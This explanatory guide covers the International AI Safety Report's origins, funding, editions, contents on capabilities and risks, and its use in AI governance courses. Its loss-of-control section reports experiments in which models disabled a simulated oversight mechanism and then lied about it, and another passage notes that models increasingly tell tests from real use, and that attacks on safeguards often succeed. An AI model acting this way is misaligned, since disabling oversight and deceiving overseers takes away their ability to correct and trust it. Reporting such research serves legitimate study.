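# The International AI Safety Report as an introduction to AI governance

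## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who stands behind it?

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks, but does not recommend policies. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. The British government commissioned the report in November 2023, after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Around thirty governments nominate experts who comment on the drafts. There are two full editions, from January 2025 and February 2026, plus an interim report from May 2024 and two short supplements.

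"General-purpose AI" means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term doesn't cover chess programs or software that only reads mammograms, however well they do those tasks.

### The Bletchley mandate

Governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because the models escape human control. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they attributed part of the danger to the fact that nobody could fully explain or predict what these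 models could do. Many of the risks would also cross borders, so the first item on their joint agenda was to identify the risks they all cared about and build shared evidence on them. The summit chair's summary, also from the UK government, gives a more political reason for building this evidence, which is that participants thought the public would trust later decisions on AI safety only if those decisions rested on evidence.

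The UK government set out the mandate on the second day, in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The mandate was to synthesize the best existing research, without conducting new studies, and to list the areas where research was most needed. It excluded policy and regulatory recommendations. The government also named Bengio as chair and promised a British secretariat to support the work.

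The mandate gives no reason for the ban on recommendations, but it was probably meant to keep governments involved. The countries at Bletchley had just agreed that their approaches to regulation might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. If the report had recommended laws to China, the EU and the US, at least one of them would probably have withdrawn its support.

The Bletchley documents use the term "frontier AI", which in the Declaration also covered some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The International AI Safety Report has instead used "general-purpose AI" since its interim version.

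### Editions and Key Updates

Each version was timed for one of the summits that followed Bletchley.

| Version | Published | Summit it was meant to inform | Experts | Who nominated the Expert Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
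| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | India, February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The figures for experts come from the front matter of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 edition also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

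The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page that accompanied the first full edition, rounds the 96 experts up to 100 and credits all of them with writing the report. Going by the names printed in the 2025 Report, about 30 people wrote it. The others were Bengio, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, a third of the total, whom governments and international organisations had nominated. The senior advisers and panel members read drafts and gave advice.

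A yearly report on AI can quickly go out of date, and the first full edition was partly out of date before it was published. The writers finished the 2025 Report on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

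The Key Updates are short supplements published between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that a single annual report could not keep up with the pace of change. The first update appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The second followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's page on it, *Second key update* (2025), was revised in June 2026 and still describes it as the second of two.

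A search by name in December 2026 found no later Key Update and no announcement of a third edition. The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office. If the old pattern holds, a third edition would come out shortly before the summit, but that is a guess based on the summit dates.

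### From first draft to final text

Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 Report began with a writing team of more than 30 people. Two lead writers worked under Bengio: Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national computing institute. Three chapter leads worked under them, and the writers of individual sections came next, most of them from universities, think tanks and AI safety organisations.

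The team first sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. It then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society groups. The senior advisers disagree with one another about a good deal. For example, Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has argued that it is better understood as a normal technology.

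The comments then went back to the writers, the chapter and lead writers, and Bengio, who used the comments they thought appropriate. None of the readers had a veto. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the rules for the interim and 2025 Reports, gives the clearest account of how the panel is supposed to work. The panel meets at least twice per report, and the secretariat collects its comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and if they can't, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

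The interim report has a section called "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section. Perhaps the disagreements shrank, or perhaps members found them less worth recording. The missing section does not imply unanimity, since the 2025 Report states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

### The secretariat and its money

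The secretariat convenes the panel, recruits writers, collates comments and gets the report out on time. It is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, with a second group at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The 2026 Report lists nine secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila.

Britain pays for at least most of the report. DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry at the time of the 2025 Report, told the MP Chi Onwurah that the UK had commissioned it and provided operational support through the secretariat. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the 2026 arrangement in the same terms. Nobody seems to have published a budget, so it is unclear how much Britain contributes or who pays the staff at Mila.

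The arrangement was supposed to be a stopgap. When the 2025 Report came out, the UK government had agreed with the other countries to go on providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home. A year later the secretariat had not moved, and the 2026 Report still carries a Crown copyright notice. (The UN Panel, a 40-member scientific body that Bengio also co-chairs, is a separate project.)

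### What "independent" means here

Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the interim report and the 2025 Report that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The government made the stronger claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

Taken literally, the second claim is hard to believe. Government nominees comment on the draft, and so do companies whose products the report covers. The reviewers of the 2026 Report include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers of the 2025 Report for making it more comprehensive, which is a kind of influence, though a welcome one.

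Under the rules, outsiders may comment on the report, but the chair and writers decide its content. The 2024 procedures give Bengio, the chair, the final word on the report's scope, its writers and its published wording. Companies can argue against a paragraph they dislike, as can the British government through its seat on the panel, but neither can remove it.

That is a real protection, and a fairly unusual one for a government-funded document, but it leaves room for less direct influence. Britain chose the chair. The secretariat, made up mostly of British officials, advises Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suit a policy audience. Either could tilt a report slightly without anyone overruling a scientist. The 2026 Report names its reviewers but omits their comments and the writers' replies, so readers cannot trace which objections changed the text.

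The outside reviewers have also changed from one edition to the next. The interim report's acknowledgements list no AI companies. The 2025 list includes one Chinese developer, Zhipu, and most of the large Western developers, but not OpenAI. The 2026 list includes OpenAI but no Chinese companies. The writers and outside reviewers also overlap somewhat. SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the 2026 Report as civil society organisations, and each had someone on the writing team.

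### What a country's backing amounts to

A government backs the report by nominating one person to its Expert Advisory Panel. Press coverage tends to describe the report as "backed" by some thirty countries, but this backing is not a treaty. Not all nominees are civil servants. In July 2025, the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice included Canada's chief science adviser, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Sony executive, while the seats for Australia and the Philippines were vacant. According to the same notice, members will share and promote the findings in their own countries.

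For example, the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the report's findings and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The page does not commit Australia to act on the findings.

A country that backs the Report does not commit itself to any law or regulatory approach, or even to the findings. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy. Governments are tied much more closely to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The disclaimer at the front of the 2026 Report adds that the text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", or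 of the supporting governments. The disclaimers in the interim and 2025 versions were stronger because they omitted "necessarily". Someone who quotes the Report as "the position of 30 governments", or as Bengio's own opinion, is therefore claiming more than the document allows.

The number of countries varies between sources, mostly because the sources count different things. The Bletchley Declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. The mandate of 2 November adds Mexico, making 29 countries and the EU. New Zealand then also nominated a panel member, which brings the total to the 30 countries of the interim and 2025 Reports. The figure of 33 adds three organisations to those 30: the EU, the UN and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations and the same three organisations, or 32 nominating bodies in all. Its phrase "over 30 countries and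 international organisations" is correct only if one counts countries and organisations together.

The United States is the country that dropped out. An official of its Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim and 2025 Reports, and the July 2025 list still included a nominee from the department. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the number of countries as 30. The panel for the 2026 Report has no US representative. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

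It is unclear why the US withdrew its support, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only weeks before, so a general retreat from international bodies is at least as plausible a reason as an objection to the text. Bengio said that wider agreement is always better. The withdrawal probably made little difference to the contents, since panel members have no vote. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write the 2026 Report, and the largest American developers reviewed it. The loss is mainly political, because the government with the most direct power over those developers no longer backs the report.

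## What does the report contain, and how does it present evidence?

The 2026 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, has three main chapters, each addressing one question. Chapter 1 (pages 16–43) covers what general-purpose AI can do now and how that might change by 2030. Chapter 2 (pages 44–95) covers the emerging risks, and Chapter 3 (pages 96–145) covers ways of managing those risks and how well they work. The list of more than 1,400 references starts on page 157. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so "now" means the end of that year, and AI has advanced since.

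### The evidence dilemma

A problem that the report calls the "evidence dilemma" connects its chapters. AI changes faster than good evidence about its effects accumulates. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

Rules based on training compute show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need extra risk management by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold may not account for.

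Policymakers who wait for conclusive proof that AI helps novices make biological weapons may never get it. The most direct test would compare how far novices get towards making a weapon with AI and with only the internet. But researchers who ran such a test, or published the results, could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they usually use harmless stand-in tasks instead.

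For each risk, the International AI Safety Report sets out what researchers know and what they don't. It gives no rule for when evidence is good enough to act on, and the ban on policy recommendations would probably have ruled one out.

### Capabilities at the end of 2025

Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Yet leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture, and a pop-up advert could derail an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) while it worked on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

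The report's main measure of progress comes from Kwa and colleagues (2025), who compiled 170 research and software tasks and rated each by how long it takes a human professional. By 2025, the best agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly half an hour, and 50% on tasks that take a little over two hours. The length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

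Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests under controlled conditions. The report warns of an "evaluation gap" between scores on such tests and usefulness in practice. This gap exists partly because a model may have seen the test questions during training, and partly because real work is messier than a test. Some studies found that programmers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster, but another found that experienced programmers doing complex work were 19% slower with AI, even though they believed it was speeding them up.

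### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

For the section on the years to 2030, the writers drew on two outside bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body best known for economic research, supplied four scenarios, each with a historical comparison:

- Progress stalls: AI can quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but it still makes things up and needs a lot of help. The comparison is with the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960.
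- Progress slows: AI is a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer but is poor at learning new skills. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in a similar way once researchers had found the easy ones.
- Progress continues: AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with only high-level direction. The comparison is with Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
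- Progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though it mostly still lags behind them at physical tasks. DNA sequencing improved at this sort of accelerating pace between 2000 and 2020.

The OECD considers all four plausible. None is assigned a probability, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical predictions from experts, gave probabilities, but for much narrower questions. Its experts saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics questions. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

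The report's closest thing to odds on the "accelerates" scenario comes from a pilot study it cites. In that study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%, but their figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI had overtaken human researchers on month-long projects.

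The International AI Safety Report also extends existing trends. If the length of tasks keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow from half an hour to 64 hours, or eight working days, after seven doublings, which would take about four years. That fits the report's projection of software projects lasting several days by 2030. The report adds that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks were tidier than real ones.

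Readers should check a projection in the main text before quoting it, because the summary boxes don't always match. In one box, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. The report uses a trend of fivefold growth a year, which gives 125-fold growth after three years and about 3,000-fold after five, so the two figures seem to cover different numbers of years.

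### The three classes of risk

Chapter 2 has eight sections, which the writers sort into three classes:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm by people who use AI. For example, scammers have cloned the voices of executives and relatives to trick victims into transferring money.
- Malfunctions are failures of the AI itself, such as a chatbot that invents a legal precedent, which then ends up in a lawyer's brief.
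- Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society. The fall in demand for freelance writers after the release of ChatGPT is one case. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.)

The classes of risk overlap, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion does not mean it is likely or severe. The kind of evidence also varies widely between risks.

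Fraud, fake sexual images, cyberattacks and ordinary errors have already harmed people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Researchers mostly lack a measure of how common such harms are, because they rely on press reports and incident databases, and many victims are too embarrassed to come forward. Evidence of errors comes from both documented cases and tests. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

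The Report gives strong evidence that cyberattackers use AI, but the evidence for how much difference this makes is weak. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out entirely on its own. Attacks have increased, but that could partly reflect better detection. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products. Many reference numbers in the Report carry an asterisk, which seems from the pattern to mark work from industry.

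The best-known number in the cyber section comes from a competition in which, according to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The main text explains that the organisers had planted these flaws in real software, and that the agent also found some unplanned ones. The result is still impressive, but the 77% applies only to the planted flaws, because nobody can know what share of all the flaws in a real program an AI has found.

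Most of the evidence on manipulation and biological weapons comes from laboratory tests. In an experiment with 1,242 people, talking with an AI shifted beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking with another person. The effect may be much smaller outside the laboratory, since a manipulator also has to get people to see the message. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

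On biological weapons, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Early studies comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet found little or no benefit from AI, but a more recent one found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Making one also takes equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, so this evidence does not show that a novice could do it.

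The section on human autonomy mixes field studies with company data. Three months after a clinic introduced AI support, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. OpenAI's data suggest that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. The report adds that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

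### How a section works: labour markets

Most sections follow roughly the same plan. The one on labour markets (pages 84–88), for example, opens with a box of "Key information", whose first point is that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are "exposed" to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI could technically perform or assist with some of a job's tasks, not that the job is forecast to disappear.

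The report then presents the evidence, starting with adoption. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with under 10% of people in many poorer countries. Productivity gains are usually 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces. Bengio and colleagues explain why such gains can create or destroy jobs. When a firm's workers produce more, it may hire more people or raise pay if demand for the product grows at least as fast, but if demand stays flat, it can make the same amount with fewer workers.

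The evidence on employment is mixed. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But on one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while other research found that freelance demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. US studies also found that employment in jobs exposed to AI fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. These results are compatible, since losses among junior staff may not show up in a national total.

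In the executive summary, "no discernible relationship" has become "no effect on overall employment". That is a stronger claim, because a study can fail to detect an effect that exists.

The International AI Safety Report then describes a disagreement among economists. Some expect AI to resemble earlier waves of automation, which caused hardship for displaced workers but led to new jobs and, for many, higher real wages in the long run. Others think AI could eventually push down both wages and employment. They disagree mainly about whether AI will one day do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether enough new work for people will appear. Slower adoption would give workers and governments more time to adjust.

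The International AI Safety Report acknowledges under "Evidence gaps" that most studies use exposure as a stand-in for actual use of AI, because data on use by occupation are scarce, especially outside the United States. Researchers also know less about the jobs that AI creates than about those it displaces. Retraining is a popular proposal, but studies of whether it works have had mixed results.

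The last part, "Challenges for policymakers", leaves the decision to governments. The same use of AI can raise productivity and put people out of work, so measures to protect workers may also hold back growth. This part comes closest to giving advice when it says that policymakers can monitor adoption, wages, employment and the skills employers want.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require AI that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

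The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control over AI. It notes that some experts find such scenarios implausible while others take even human extinction seriously, and it calls the risk one of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". It is firmer that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities. Its evidence of early signs comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This shows that a model can behave this way under pressure, but is little evidence of how often it would do so in normal use.

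### Risk management

Chapter 3 has the least evidence of real-world results. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of these frameworks contain "if-then commitments", such as a commitment to add security measures and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon.

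The frameworks differ in how they respond to the highest level of risk. Meta would stop development, whereas NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. There are no standardised outside audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

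Researchers have tested technical safeguards more thoroughly, mostly by attacking them. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attacks now succeed less often in developers' own tests, but Bengio and colleagues still call the success rate "relatively high". They therefore favour "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers of protection so that one can stop what another misses.

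Safeguarding open-weight models is harder because anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall them. The best of them were about a year or less behind the best closed models. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In one study, this protected against harmful modification ten times more effectively than defences added later.

The final layer is society itself. For instance, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals or power companies can prepare for cyberattacks. According to the report, there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

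### How the editions differ

All three versions use the same three classes of risk, but the 2026 Report is much shorter than the 2025 Report and covers fewer risks.

| | Interim report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages before the references | 90 | 229 | 156 |
| Risk categories | The three classes, plus cross-cutting risk factors | The three classes, plus the effect of open-weight models | The three classes |
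| Sections on individual risks | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Main additions | – | Open-weight models; evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers | Human autonomy; societal resilience; OECD scenarios and new forecasts |
| No longer separate sections | – | Assessment methods; cross-cutting risk factors | Bias; environment; privacy; copyright; global divide in AI research; market concentration |

The interim report has a separate chapter on methods for assessing AI. The 2025 Report reorganises the material around the needs of policymakers, as Bengio explains in the foreword, and adds the passages on evidence gaps that are now a standard part of each section.

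The 2026 Report leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright because it has a narrower focus on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues chose that focus after "extensive consultation", on the grounds that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, are considering the broader effects of AI. Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, since the Report still covers harm from AI-generated media, which it counts among the risks with robust evidence.

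The report still covers parts of the dropped topics elsewhere. It discusses copyright as a reason why companies withhold information about their training data, and weak performance in less common languages as a limit on what AI can do. It now treats energy use mainly as something that could slow AI progress, whereas the 2025 Report had a section on it as a risk to the environment.

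## How do courses use the report, and which parts should a newcomer read first?

Course organisers mostly assign extracts from the International AI Safety Report, chosen to suit the topic they are teaching. Student groups at Harvard and Berkeley used it to introduce the risks of AI. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety, uses it to teach how companies and governments manage those risks. Other courses make it optional or leave it out.

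These few examples are not a survey, and most come from universities in English-speaking countries or from groups already worried about AI, so they are weak evidence of how often teachers in general assign the report. None of the course pages mentions a test of what readers learn from it, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one.

### As an overview of the risks

The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard runs an introductory reading group on AI policy, which it calls a fellowship. In its draft syllabus for that summer, AISST (2025) opened the second week, on the risks of advanced AI, with five extracts from the interim report:

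- the executive summary (pages 9–14)
- malicious use (pages 41–47)
- loss of control (pages 51–53)
- labour markets, the global AI divide and market concentration (pages 54–59)
- societal factors that make many risks worse (pages 66–67)

Together they come to 24 pages, a little over a quarter of the main text.

AISST's earlier version of the same week, for a spring fellowship, opened with about seven pages of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, covering the paper's summary and most of its section on malicious use. The other three readings were the same in both versions: a paper on harms from AI agents, an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why it could be hard to make AI do what people want, and three more pages of Hendrycks, mostly on why an AI might seek power.

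Hendrycks and colleagues set out to persuade. They cover only catastrophes, tell short stories about how each could happen, and recommend ways to prevent them. The interim report also covers less dramatic harms, such as job losses, and describes where experts disagree. It gives a newcomer a broader and more cautious overview, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain better why some researchers fear a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense for AISST to combine the interim report, for breadth, with the other readings, for arguments.

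The change made the week's reading much longer, though. The reading times in the spring syllabus work out at about two minutes a page. At that pace, the five extracts take 48 minutes, compared with 12 for the Hendrycks pages they replaced, and the whole week's reading takes almost an hour and a half. In *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, AISST had told online participants to expect about an hour of reading per meeting.

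BASIS, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted its autumn 2025 syllabus from Harvard's, so the report's inclusion is weak evidence that a second group chose it independently. BASIS kept both Hendrycks extracts and listed the interim report last in the week's readings, without specifying pages. Reading all 90 pages would take about three hours at AISST's pace, and probably few students read them all.

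Both groups assigned the 2024 text after the 2025 Report had replaced it. The new edition came out more than four months before applications closed for the Harvard summer fellowship. Neither syllabus includes a reason, and perhaps the organisers reused an older list. Their students missed the 2025 edition's additions on open-weight models and evidence gaps. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, a page for spring 2026 applicants, refers to a newer syllabus from autumn 2025, so the Harvard group may have switched since then.

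An organiser updating these lists can't replace every section with its 2026 equivalent, because the 2026 Report no longer has all of them. For the global AI divide and market concentration, courses can still use the 2025 Report.

### As a guide to risk management

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course of about 40 hours in six units. It is for engineers who want to understand policy, people working in fields such as law or diplomacy, and anyone considering a career in AI governance. Participants need no technical qualification, but BlueDot advises some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks.

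The second unit, BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, covers which institutions have power over AI and when new rules could be passed. Participants read "Key developments" and Section 3, on risk management, from the *Extended Summary for Policymakers*, an official summary of the 2026 Report that is published separately. BlueDot does not assign the summary's section on risks in this unit, presumably because participants should already know the basics.

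The other required readings cover what the report leaves out or treats briefly:

- *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, compares companies' own safety policies. Participants read the parts on which capabilities trigger extra precautions and when a company would halt development.
- An article in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, asks whether any law required anyone to report a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The answer is "unclear".
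- Three more readings cover the timetable for AI legislation in the US, China's use of standards and evaluations, and what Britain could do without new laws.

BlueDot asks participants to keep in mind throughout the unit that an institution may have the legal authority to act but lack the staff, access or technical ability to do so. The report is useful background because it describes the available measures, but participants need the other readings to work out who could impose them. An earlier version of the page, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, listed the Extended Summary first. The *Lawfare* article is now first.

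BlueDot relies on other sources for AI capabilities. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* shows that the first unit covers METR, the research group Epoch, and system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its test results. These sources can follow new models more closely than a yearly report can.

BlueDot Impact also hosts the *AI Governance Club*, a weekly discussion on Zoom. One session covered sections 3.1 and 3.2 of the full 2026 Report, which explain why AI risks are hard to manage and what companies and governments currently do about them. The two sections take up 23 pages (97–119), a reasonable amount for one meeting. The session began with a short summary for people who had not finished the reading, followed by open discussion.

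### As background reading or the subject of a talk

At Stanford, the report is optional. Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the syllabus for an autumn course across law, computer science, communication and political science, listed the executive summary of the 2025 Report as supplementary reading for the first lecture. The lecture was about competing visions of AI's future, and the required texts were:

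- *AI 2027* (71 pages), a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research
- *AI as Normal Technology* (41 pages), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of whom contributed to the 2026 Report
- *Unresolved Debates about the Future of AI* (20 pages), by the policy researcher Helen Toner

The report doesn't offer an alternative to these visions, which may be why it was optional reading. For the lecture on international governance, Persily and colleagues left it out and required the final report of the UN's AI advisory body, another official document.

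The last lecture included two papers on the problem behind the evidence dilemma. Rishi Bommasani was the lead writer of one and Stephen Casper of the other, and both helped write the 2026 Report. A student who finds the report's treatment of the dilemma too brief could read these papers next, which are 5 and 13 pages long.

Some groups have turned the report into talks. At King's College London, Mason-Williams, Kirch and Sage (2025), in *Reflections on The International AI Safety Report*, presented a series on the three parts of the 2025 Report, which cover capabilities, risks and risk management. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington made 41 slides on the same edition, titled *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (2025). Fourteen slides cover the risks and only eight cover managing them, so they are a better introduction to the risks than to risk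 management.

Knott also added news and opinions. On one slide, Knott warns that the report's account of AI's energy use predates DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models seemed to need less computing power. Another slide lists what outside testers of AI need, including expertise, money and access to information, and Knott comments, "Okay, so ask for these things!" The report's mandate rules out such requests, but a lecturer can make them. The slides are a quick introduction to the 2025 Report, as long as readers notice which sentences are Knott's own.

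### Reading lists without the report

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers AI one of the world's most pressing problems, leaves the report off two prominent lists. One of them, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, is marked as updated in April 2026, after the 2026 Report came out. The organisation says it chose texts with "the most influential ideas shaping the current debate". Most of them argue for a position, such as that AI will transform the world within a few years or that this will take decades.

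The other list, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, has 57 resources. The official documents it suggests are American: the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. But the list also recommends BlueDot's governance course, so anyone who takes the course will come across the report anyway.

The report is also missing from *Week 7*, the governance week of the MIT AI Alignment curriculum. The week's 33 core, recommended and further readings are mostly about legal liability, control over computing power, export controls and other regulatory tools. They include a report on AI trends by the UK AI Security Institute, so the organisers don't object to official documents. They may have wanted more detail on particular laws and policies than a general review can provide.

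### A reading plan for the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues is 221 pages long, but the last 65 are references. The plan below allows three minutes a page instead of AISST's two, because newcomers will need to stop at unfamiliar terms. The plan comes in different lengths, and each works on its own.

| Time | What to read | Pages | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Executive summary | 11–13 (3 pages) | It has a short paragraph on each of the eight risks |
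| | Introduction | 14–15 (2 pages) | It explains which kinds of risk have strong evidence and which rest on laboratory studies or theory |
| | Labour market impacts | 84–88 (5 pages) | It shows how a full section handles mixed evidence, and needs no technical background |
| Three hours | *Extended Summary for Policymakers* | Separate document (allow an hour) | It replaces the executive summary and gives more detail |
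| | What is general-purpose AI? | 17–25 (9 pages) | It explains training and computing power, which come up in many proposed rules |
| | Loss of control | 76–83 (8 pages) | Experts disagree sharply about this risk, and many other introductory readings argue about it |
| | Technical and institutional challenges | 97–104 (8 pages) | It explains why AI is hard to govern |
| | Risk management practices | 105–119 (15 pages) | It covers what companies and governments already do |
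| Two days | Day 1: introduction, Chapters 1 and 2 | 14–95 (82 pages) | The risks are easier to judge after the account of how AI works |
| | Day 2, morning: Chapter 3 and conclusion | 96–146 (51 pages) | It is the part most directly about governance |
| | Day 2, afternoon: three of the cited studies | – | They show how well the report's claims match its sources |

The half-hour plan leaves out "Key developments" (page 10), even though BlueDot assigns the corresponding part of the Extended Summary. That page lists what has changed since the 2025 Report, so it is of little use to someone who has not read that edition, but it is a good place to start for people returning to the subject. One listed change is that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

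The executive summary shrank from 10 pages in the 2025 Report, by the Stanford syllabus's count, to 3 in the 2026 Report. It is now easy to read in one sitting, but it leaves out most of the studies behind its claims and has no reference numbers.

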